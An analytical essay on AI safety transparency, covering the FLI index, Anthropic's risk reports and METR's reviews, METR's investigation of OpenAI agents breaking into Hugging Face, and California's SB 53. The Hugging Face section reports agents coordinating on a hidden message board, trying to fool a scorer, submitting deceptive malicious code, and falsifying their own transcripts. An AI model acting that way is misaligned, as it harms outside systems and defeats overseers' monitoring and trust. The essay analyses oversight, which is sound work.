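The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). In the latest edition, seven outside experts grade nine companies from A to F on how responsibly they behave, using 37 indicators and drawing on public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The index found that AI companies were weakening their safety commitments, and public radio stations covered the finding in July 2026 in WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

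Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Small differences between grades mean little. OpenAI appears to have dropped from a C+ to a C because it missed the C+ cutoff by 0.02, and one passage of the report still gives it a C+.

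The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. Anthropic replaced its pledge with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

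One indicator in the Foundation Model Transparency Index is whether a company discloses the thresholds at which it considers a risk unacceptable. A company that replaces a strict threshold with a lax one keeps its point as long as it publishes the new threshold, so the index would not reflect the change.

The experts also found that almost no company gets an independent review of its safety tests. Some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, pay their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testing finished, so the findings came too late to prevent any harm from that early use.

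Judging companies on their conduct also has drawbacks. Each expert chooses how to weight the indicators, and the individual grades are confidential, so readers can't reconstruct how Meta got its D+. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own priorities. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably refuse to endorse that call and still test its products well.

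The institute writes that it can't verify companies' claims either and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also admits that it is hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't disclose its practices. This may be one reason the two indices give similar results. Eight companies appear in both, and their rankings have a rank correlation of about 0.79, where 1 would mean identical orders. DeepSeek's position differs the most, at fourth of the eight for transparency and seventh for conduct.

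Gray Swan's tests of AI models avoid this problem because they don't depend on anything the developer writes. Google did well on prompt injection and badly on cheating. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the project covers 17 benchmarks, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios. Such tests can show how a finished model behaves, but not whether anyone inside the company objected to releasing it, or how the company handled the objection.

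## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

A company's claim that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe depends partly on how it trains, uses and guards them internally, which outsiders can't see. Anthropic publishes long arguments for this claim about its Claude models. It has also shown some of the evidence to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an outside nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, and let METR publish a judgement.

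### Counts, cards and arguments

Anthropic's least detailed disclosures are on its Transparency Hub, a section of its website with counts such as the number of accounts it has banned. Like Microsoft's incident figures, that number depends on how much misuse the company notices.

The system cards are more detailed. The one for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes an exercise on biological threats. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. But graders have never given a report from these exercises more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi complains that Anthropic doesn't say what score would have triggered stricter rules.

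In a risk report, Anthropic has to explain what such results mean for the chance of a catastrophe.

### From practice run to policy

Anthropic published its first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on 28 October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called it practice for possible future obligations. They concluded that the risk of Claude contributing to a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend, was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published the same day.

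Anthropic's next report was a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. The company's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required a written case about misalignment once a model's ability to do AI research crossed a certain threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote on the policy's web page that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. It therefore published the report anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

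Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, introduced risk reports that cover all of the company's deployed models. Version 3.2 followed on 29 April. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that helps choose Anthropic's board, request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, has separate sections on selecting reviewers, on their timing and access, and on the contents of a review.

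These reports matter more because the same rewrite weakened Anthropic's pledge to pause AI development on its own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance think tank GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. It also expects the risk reports to make Anthropic more transparent, though they still rely largely on self-reporting.

METR's access has varied a lot from one review to the next:

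| Anthropic's report | Anthropic's rating of the risk | METR's review | What Anthropic gave METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on sabotage, October 2025 | Very low, not fully negligible | 28 October 2025 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, other material |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Very low | 12 March 2026 | Unredacted report, other material |
| February 2026 report, automated research | Very low | 8 May 2026 | A confidential supplement and answers to questions |
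| August 2026 report, misalignment | Low | 20 October 2026 | The internal report only |
| August 2026 report, automated research | Low | 5 November 2026 | A private version and extensive internal data |

### How the August 2026 report is built

Anthropic's latest risk report, published on 14 August 2026, covers the period to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) points out that the report rates misalignment risk "low", up from "very low" in February. The headline refers to the report's disclosure that filters meant to stop Claude from helping build biological weapons weren't running on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Neither Microsoft nor Google published a figure this unflattering in its company-wide report for 2026.

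The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight numbered claims and the evidence for them. One claim is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely". Another is that if a model did have this problem, Anthropic's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

The implied risk depends heavily on what these words mean. If "very unlikely" means 2 percent and the safeguards work 60 percent of the time, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is 0.8 percent (0.02 × 0.4). If the figures are 10 percent and 50 percent, which some readers would describe in the same words, the chance is 5 percent.

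The numbering makes the argument much easier to criticise than a general assurance of safety, because a reader who rejects one claim can see which parts of the conclusion depended on it. Anthropic also lists reasons it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It includes Claude's review of the assessment, though Claude is not an independent reviewer.

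### Can Claude replace a junior researcher?

METR's May 2026 review is a good one to follow in detail, because Anthropic redacted nothing from it. It concerns the February report's section on automated research. An AI system that could do research by itself might speed up work on weapons, or on more powerful AI, faster than anyone could prepare for the results. Anthropic claimed that the risk of a catastrophe of this kind from Opus 4.6, or from any less capable Anthropic model, was very low. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the argument went roughly like this:

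1. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, so automation there can serve as an early sign of automation in other fields.
2. Opus 4.6 can't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
3. It is therefore not close to fully automating AI research.
4. So the risk from automated research in any field is very low.

Anthropic could no longer support the second step with its usual tests, because Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them for the scores to show its limits. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven employees chose the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted the five who gave other answers, and later reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

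METR saw more than the public did. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could also use what it had learned from its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

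The section on automated research had no marked redactions of that kind, but much of the evidence was never included. Anthropic decided what to leave out, and METR did not assess whether those decisions were appropriate. Anthropic also had the right to redact or veto METR's review, but did neither.

### A conclusion METR accepted on other grounds

METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. It had several objections to the survey, the most serious being that the lowest answer, "unlikely", covered everything from 0 to 50 percent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 percent, they could all have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported the same result. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1 percent" or letting people write down any percentage.

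The follow-up conversations were a smaller concern. Anthropic contacted only the employees whose answers implied more risk, so it would have missed anyone who misread the question and ticked "unlikely". METR had only summaries of the conversations, in which it saw no sign of strong pressure. It also criticised the wording of one table of questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR's other objections would stand even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic had given no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity. More importantly, the danger may not require full automation. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up dramatically even if people still chose the direction. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" on whether ruling out full automation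 was enough to call the risk low.

METR accepted the overall conclusion partly because of what Anthropic told it in correspondence, and partly because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the model's record in public use. The model had been on the market for months without any credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. That record is reasonable evidence, but it only exists after a release, so Anthropic couldn't have used it to decide whether to release Opus 4.6, and there is no such record for a model that only Anthropic's staff use.

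### The employee who didn't answer

METR also found a factual error. One of the five employees Anthropic contacted had never directly said that Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different", but had still counted the missing answer as a no. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in its original review. In fact, after the follow-ups, 15 employees put the chance below 50 percent and one didn't answer.

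The mistake didn't change METR's conclusion, but no outsider could have caught it from the published report. METR expected Anthropic to correct the text and prepared a second version of its review without this objection. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed both the original sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and a revision from Anthropic. So METR's comments seem to lead to corrections, at least in the wording. The objections to the survey's design are harder to address afterwards, because Anthropic would have to survey its staff again.

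### Collecting the evidence instead of reading it

In the May review, METR judged whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from the evidence, most of which Anthropic had produced and selected. A reviewer working from such evidence can spot a bad inference or a miscounted answer, but can't easily spot a fact the company overlooked.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Staff noticed the omission only in August, while they were collecting material for METR.

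METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had agreed in March that the sabotage risk from this model was very low. The January incident was relevant, though it wouldn't necessarily have changed that conclusion, since the report concerned catastrophes. METR couldn't have considered the incident because Anthropic didn't yet know about it. Anthropic later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

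METR has increasingly gathered evidence itself. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. In its largest project at the company, which ended in the autumn, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, using internal benchmark scores, interviews and informal staff polls.

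The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers were still in charge. In May, METR had described a similar situation when it warned that progress could speed up well before full automation.

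Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure isn't directly comparable with the pace of progress, because the faster work may still have to wait for computing power or may not matter much. But the gap between reported productivity and the pace of progress is a good reason not to base a safety argument on employees' estimates of their own productivity.

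The project also affected METR's view of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models covered posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic clarified in April that this threshold concerns AI doubling the rate of progress in overall capabilities compared with 2018 to 2024.

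METR's figure of 1.9 doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If AI caused two thirds of the increase, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of 1.6, short of a doubling. But METR used a more recent baseline than Anthropic's, which is 2018 to 2024. If progress had already sped up by the time of METR's baseline, the increase over Anthropic's baseline would be larger.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has probably been crossed. Anthropic disagreed in its November system card for Mythos 5.2, but thezvi argues that Anthropic couldn't confidently say this after METR's findings. However, METR's estimate included a newer internal model, so the two assessments didn't cover quite the same thing.

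### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant would generally have a conflict of interest after living with or dating the people under audit.

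METR takes no funding from Anthropic or other AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on Anthropic for access, so it has a reason to soften its criticism if it wants to be invited back. The Trust's power to approve reviewers helps only a little, because Anthropic still selects the candidates.

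METR has so far been willing to criticize Anthropic. It published its view that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate when Anthropic could still have vetoed the review. It also said at the time that it wanted to end such vetoes. Under terms Anthropic announced in October, the company can no longer veto METR's findings, though it can still require redactions.

Another weakness is the delay between a report and its review. METR began its review of the February report on 6 March and published it nine weeks later. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report's claim nor the review covered. In comments reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company first had models of that class in February.

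The reviews also vary in depth and scope, from 11 weeks inside the company to a careful reading of one chapter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work done for METR as "relatively lightweight" and says it relied solely on the report. METR didn't review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and says it lacks the relevant expertise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has published a pilot review of the previous report and is now reviewing the August report's chapter on those weapons.

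### More access, more redactions

Here are the four questions for three claims from this case. The last claim is METR's own.

| Claim | Precise enough to be false? | Evidence public? | Can an outsider repeat the test? | Independent confirmation from inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Only if "very low" has a stated meaning | Partly: a summary of the survey | Partly: anyone can test the model, but not survey the staff | Yes, but METR also relied on outside evidence |
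| None of the 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold | Yes | No, only a summary | No | No: METR found that one hadn't answered |
| Scores for Anthropic's models are rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 | Yes | Partly | Only for released models | Yes: METR used internal data |

The claim about the pace of progress is the one best confirmed by a reviewer with inside access, but readers can see little of what METR saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached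 a different conclusion from the same material.

Anthropic says it removed information that could speed up other developers. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

The reason for these redactions is serious, because helping competitors build powerful AI faster could increase the risk. But that reason should weaken with time. Details of a training method that would help competitors in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later, so Anthropic could agree in advance to publish METR's redacted evidence then.

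## METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports mostly concerned what AI models might do, but in August 2026 METR investigated a break-in that OpenAI's agents had carried out. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) said so publicly. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the agents' records.

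### What the agents did

The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can exploit a particular flaw in a program. The agent proves its success by submitting a "flag", data that it should be able to get only by exploiting that flaw. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on such tasks and intended each to work alone. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because exploiting the flaw didn't give access to the flag.

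METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used a shared software store as an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, they worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

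OpenAI wasn't running the check. The agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags they had calculated.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the records.

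OpenAI planned a single two-day visit. It first provided about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning, and later about 200 more. The full contents of the message board arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the researchers said they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how complete the records were.

On a second visit, from 5 to 6 August, METR's investigators tested how much of the activity the transcripts covered. They took random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

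OpenAI then ran a simple search for every agent that had used the board, which produced about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. On the third visit, from 15 to 16 August, the researchers sampled 100 messages and identified the likely author of 99. METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because a result of 99 in 100 is compatible with up to about 4.7 percent of messages coming from other agents. Many transcripts were also missing short stretches, so METR estimates that they cover a bit over 90 percent of the activity.

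The researchers could tell that most of the activity was missing from the transcripts only because they had a second set of records to compare them with. OpenAI deserves credit for confirming the problem and inviting them back, particularly since METR had offered to publish with the gaps disclosed.

The extra visits also changed the findings. The researchers learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. Cotra said the researchers took until their last day to understand the complex way the agents organised themselves, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

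### An AI model as the main reader

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far too much for three people to read. The researchers gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. It searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving or warning people. Other AI agents then examined the results and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers spot-checked this work and read selected passages.

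The analysis contained errors. One AI analyst overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to accept the attackers' point of view. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the AI analyst didn't make the deception clear. A second analyst suggested that the concern was overstated, partly because other agents on the board had approved the action. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but wasn't confident it would have noticed a lie.

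These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The researchers could check a quoted passage against the transcript, and they counted messages with fairly simple text searches. A finding that something was rare is less secure because the model may have missed cases. METR found only three to six instances of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none in which the agent alerted one. There may have been more, since the search for falsified transcripts missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

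A second review of the transcripts by another developer's model would have been useful. OpenAI would understandably not want to send them to a competitor, but it could have run a downloadable model on its own computers.

### What the appendix discloses and withholds

METR's methodology appendix is more detailed than anything in the company-wide reports. It explains how the researchers sampled messages, lists the twelve searches, and prints many of the text patterns they used to sort messages. It also explains how they estimated the time of each action, since the transcripts gave only start and end times. When they tested this method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. METR also admits that it no longer remembers some of the searches from the first visit.

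*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) acknowledges that the appendix doesn't include the prompts or code. The prompts define what the model was counting. METR reports that at least 20 percent of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier estimates using looser criteria were around 50 percent. Readers can't judge which figure is better without seeing the prompts.

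OpenAI withheld other material to protect its intellectual property. METR's private report contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the internal research model that did most of the hacking. This information could have helped readers judge whether other models might behave the same way.

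### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. METR's work had informed OpenAI's report, but METR hadn't seen it before publication or checked its claims.

| Point | METR | OpenAI | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models involved | About 95 percent internal research model, 5 percent GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly the research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes |
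| Impossible tasks | 30 to 40 percent, as estimated by ExploitGym's developers | No model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) | Roughly |
| Working Hugging Face credentials that one agent found on 10 July | Two | 14 | No |
| Main aim of the attack | To learn how the scorer worked | To find solutions to the tasks | Partly |
| Falsified records | At least 96 transcripts | No observed effect on the logs that graders or monitors see | Apparently not |
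| Attempts to deceive people | Rare | Little evidence | Yes |
| Success | No general way to fool the scorer by 13 July | The agents "successfully completed" their objectives | No, unless OpenAI meant only the break-in |

The disagreement about credentials is minor, but one of the two figures is probably wrong, and neither organisation explains the difference.

The disagreement about motive affects which safeguards would help. If agents are only looking for solutions, a company can reduce the risk by keeping the answers offline. That wouldn't stop agents that are trying to study the scorer and manipulate it. METR's evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Its AI analyst classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about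 30. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

METR's interpretation is still more convincing, because the agents could already calculate their flags and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. But the evidence for any motive is the agents' written reasoning, which can be incomplete, as Google's training run for Gemini 4 Argon showed.

The disagreement about falsified records is harder to resolve. METR found that agents had changed the recorded output of commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts OpenAI gave it. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". Every case METR found was a small, obvious experiment. OpenAI may have been referring to different logs, or to attempts it had seen during training. Since OpenAI now relies more on automated monitors that read agents'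 reasoning and actions, it should explain which records the agents could alter.

### The decisions METR couldn't examine

On 28 July, METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind. According to The Decoder, the main questions were what had motivated an AI system's misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced those motives. METR's agreement with OpenAI a day later covered the agents' reasoning but not the role of training, how well the safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread, or how OpenAI had investigated it and planned to prevent another.

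The formal period ran from 26 June to 13 July, though METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and on 19 July they gained extensive control over parts of OpenAI's own research systems. The Indian Express quotes Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, as saying the attack on OpenAI's systems was probably more important for judging the incident's severity.

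Readers have to rely on OpenAI's own report for these events, and it contains some embarrassing admissions. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board but decided not to stop it. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken over the software store. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the cybersecurity evaluations two days later.

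OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet understand the significance of the messages. That may be true, but METR couldn't interview those leaders about it or read what staff had told them, because OpenAI's response was outside the investigation's scope.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But an alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and the staff who received the June alert let the evaluation continue. OpenAI has since addressed that failure more directly by saying that it expects teams to pause an activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

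OpenAI also claims that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It attributes the result to its ChatGPT setup in one passage and to Codex, its coding product, in another, and doesn't give the rate without these measures. If, for example, 5 percent of 20,000 agents would attack something without them, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten attackers. A single agent was enough to start the main message board.

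### Who changed METR's report

In October, RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, a Russian-language summary of a Reuters story, reported that OpenAI had changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public information. It added that the researchers said their main conclusions hadn't changed.

METR's account differs on who made the changes. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information, but METR says it made the other changes itself, in response to OpenAI's feedback. These included corrections and changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. OpenAI responded to drafts in four rounds between 2 and 24 August. METR describes the last response as "redactions and final edits", so OpenAI may have suggested some of the final wording.

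METR also explains in a footnote why it might have been too accommodating. It depends on good relationships with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report could discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says these considerations affected its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive conclusions.

Edits that soften findings or make them less prominent are a bigger concern than the redactions. METR states at the top of the report that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, OpenAI says that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Readers can't learn from either statement what METR softened or moved to a less prominent place. Publishing the earlier drafts, with the confidential parts removed,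 would let readers see and judge those changes.

### What inside access added

A company-wide transparency report could have mentioned the break-in and listed the fixes, much as Microsoft did with its Copilot logging flaw, but it would not have included an outsider's test of whether the company had found all the relevant records. OpenAI would also have had little reason to publicise some of METR's findings. For example, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack, and ethical concerns rarely stopped them, even though many recognised the attack was outside their task.

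In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) says that OpenAI's report left most of the important questions unanswered and that METR's revealed far more. Readers still need both, because OpenAI's report is better on the months before the attack.

METR still had to trust OpenAI on several points. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted and that METR was missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. METR couldn't search OpenAI's systems or question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. Agents may also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, since they had gained enough access to edit or delete messages a day earlier. METR thinks important changes are unlikely but can't rule them out. Readers have to trust METR's account because the transcripts aren't public.

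| Claim | Precise enough to be false? | Evidence public? | Can an outsider repeat the test? | Independent confirmation from inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack (METR) | Yes | Partly: the method and some excerpts | No | Yes, using records OpenAI supplied |
| The main motive was to learn about the scorer (METR) | Partly: motives overlap | Partly: totals and excerpts | No | Yes, but an AI model classified the motives |
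| Tampering didn't affect the logs that graders or monitors see (OpenAI) | Partly: it's unclear which logs | No | No | No: METR found falsified transcripts |
| Current monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day earlier (OpenAI) | Yes | No | No | None reported |
| Agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July (OpenAI) | Yes | Partly: accounts by both companies and METR | No | Yes: METR's review and Hugging Face's own investigation |

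The dates of the break-in have the strongest support because Hugging Face also had records. Fortune (2026) describes Hugging Face's 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed. OpenAI says that when the two companies compared evidence on 20 July, Hugging Face had already found the address of one of OpenAI's servers in its investigation.

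## Reports required by law in California and the EU, and the G7's common questionnaire

Microsoft and Google choose what goes into their annual reports, and OpenAI agreed to the scope of METR's investigation before it began. California and the EU now legally require developers of the most powerful models to include certain information in their reports, so they can't leave it out because it looks bad. The G7's common questionnaire is weaker because companies answer it voluntarily.

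### Which models and risks California's law covers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest law of its kind in the United States (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, has the full text (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", which train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

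The threshold is high enough to exclude the model that AI21 Labs described in 2024, which took 6 × 10²³ operations to train, about 1/170 of the threshold. Outsiders often can't tell whether a model is above the line, because Google and others keep their training compute secret. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem, since it told the state's Department of Technology to consider, when recommending changes to the definitions, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

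SB 53 is also limited to catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

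Most of what Microsoft and Google cover in their annual reports falls outside this definition. If a chatbot gave 50 people a day dangerous medical advice, each case would probably be a separate incident, so the total would never count as a catastrophe. The gaps in Copilot's audit log and the filters on MAI-Image-2 also fall outside the definition.

### What companies must publish

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, assessments by third parties, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law doesn't specify what the approach should be, so a company can comply as easily with a lax threshold as with a strict one.

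Once a company has published its framework, however, breaking it is illegal. This is a big change from the voluntary pledges, though it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The other public document is a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer has to include eleven items. Seven are basic facts: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The remaining four are summaries of:

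- the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- other steps the company took to follow its framework.

The company can put all of this in a system card. It must publish the report before or when it deploys the model, a clear improvement on the voluntary system. Calling a model "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would probably not excuse a late card, because SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use. The law exempts releases whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company might argue that this covers an experimental release to the public, but I doubt that many courts would agree.

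The requirement on third-party evaluators is much weaker. A company that used none can comply by saying so. If it used some, it doesn't have to name them or publish what they found. Google's vague reference to "third party evaluator(s)" in its report on Gemini 3 Pro would probably have met this requirement.

Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must say what type of information they removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the two versions later.

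A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to post documentation about the data they used to train any generative AI system released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). It therefore applies to many companies that are too small to be covered by SB 53. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2026.

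### Gemini 4 Argon's report against the statute

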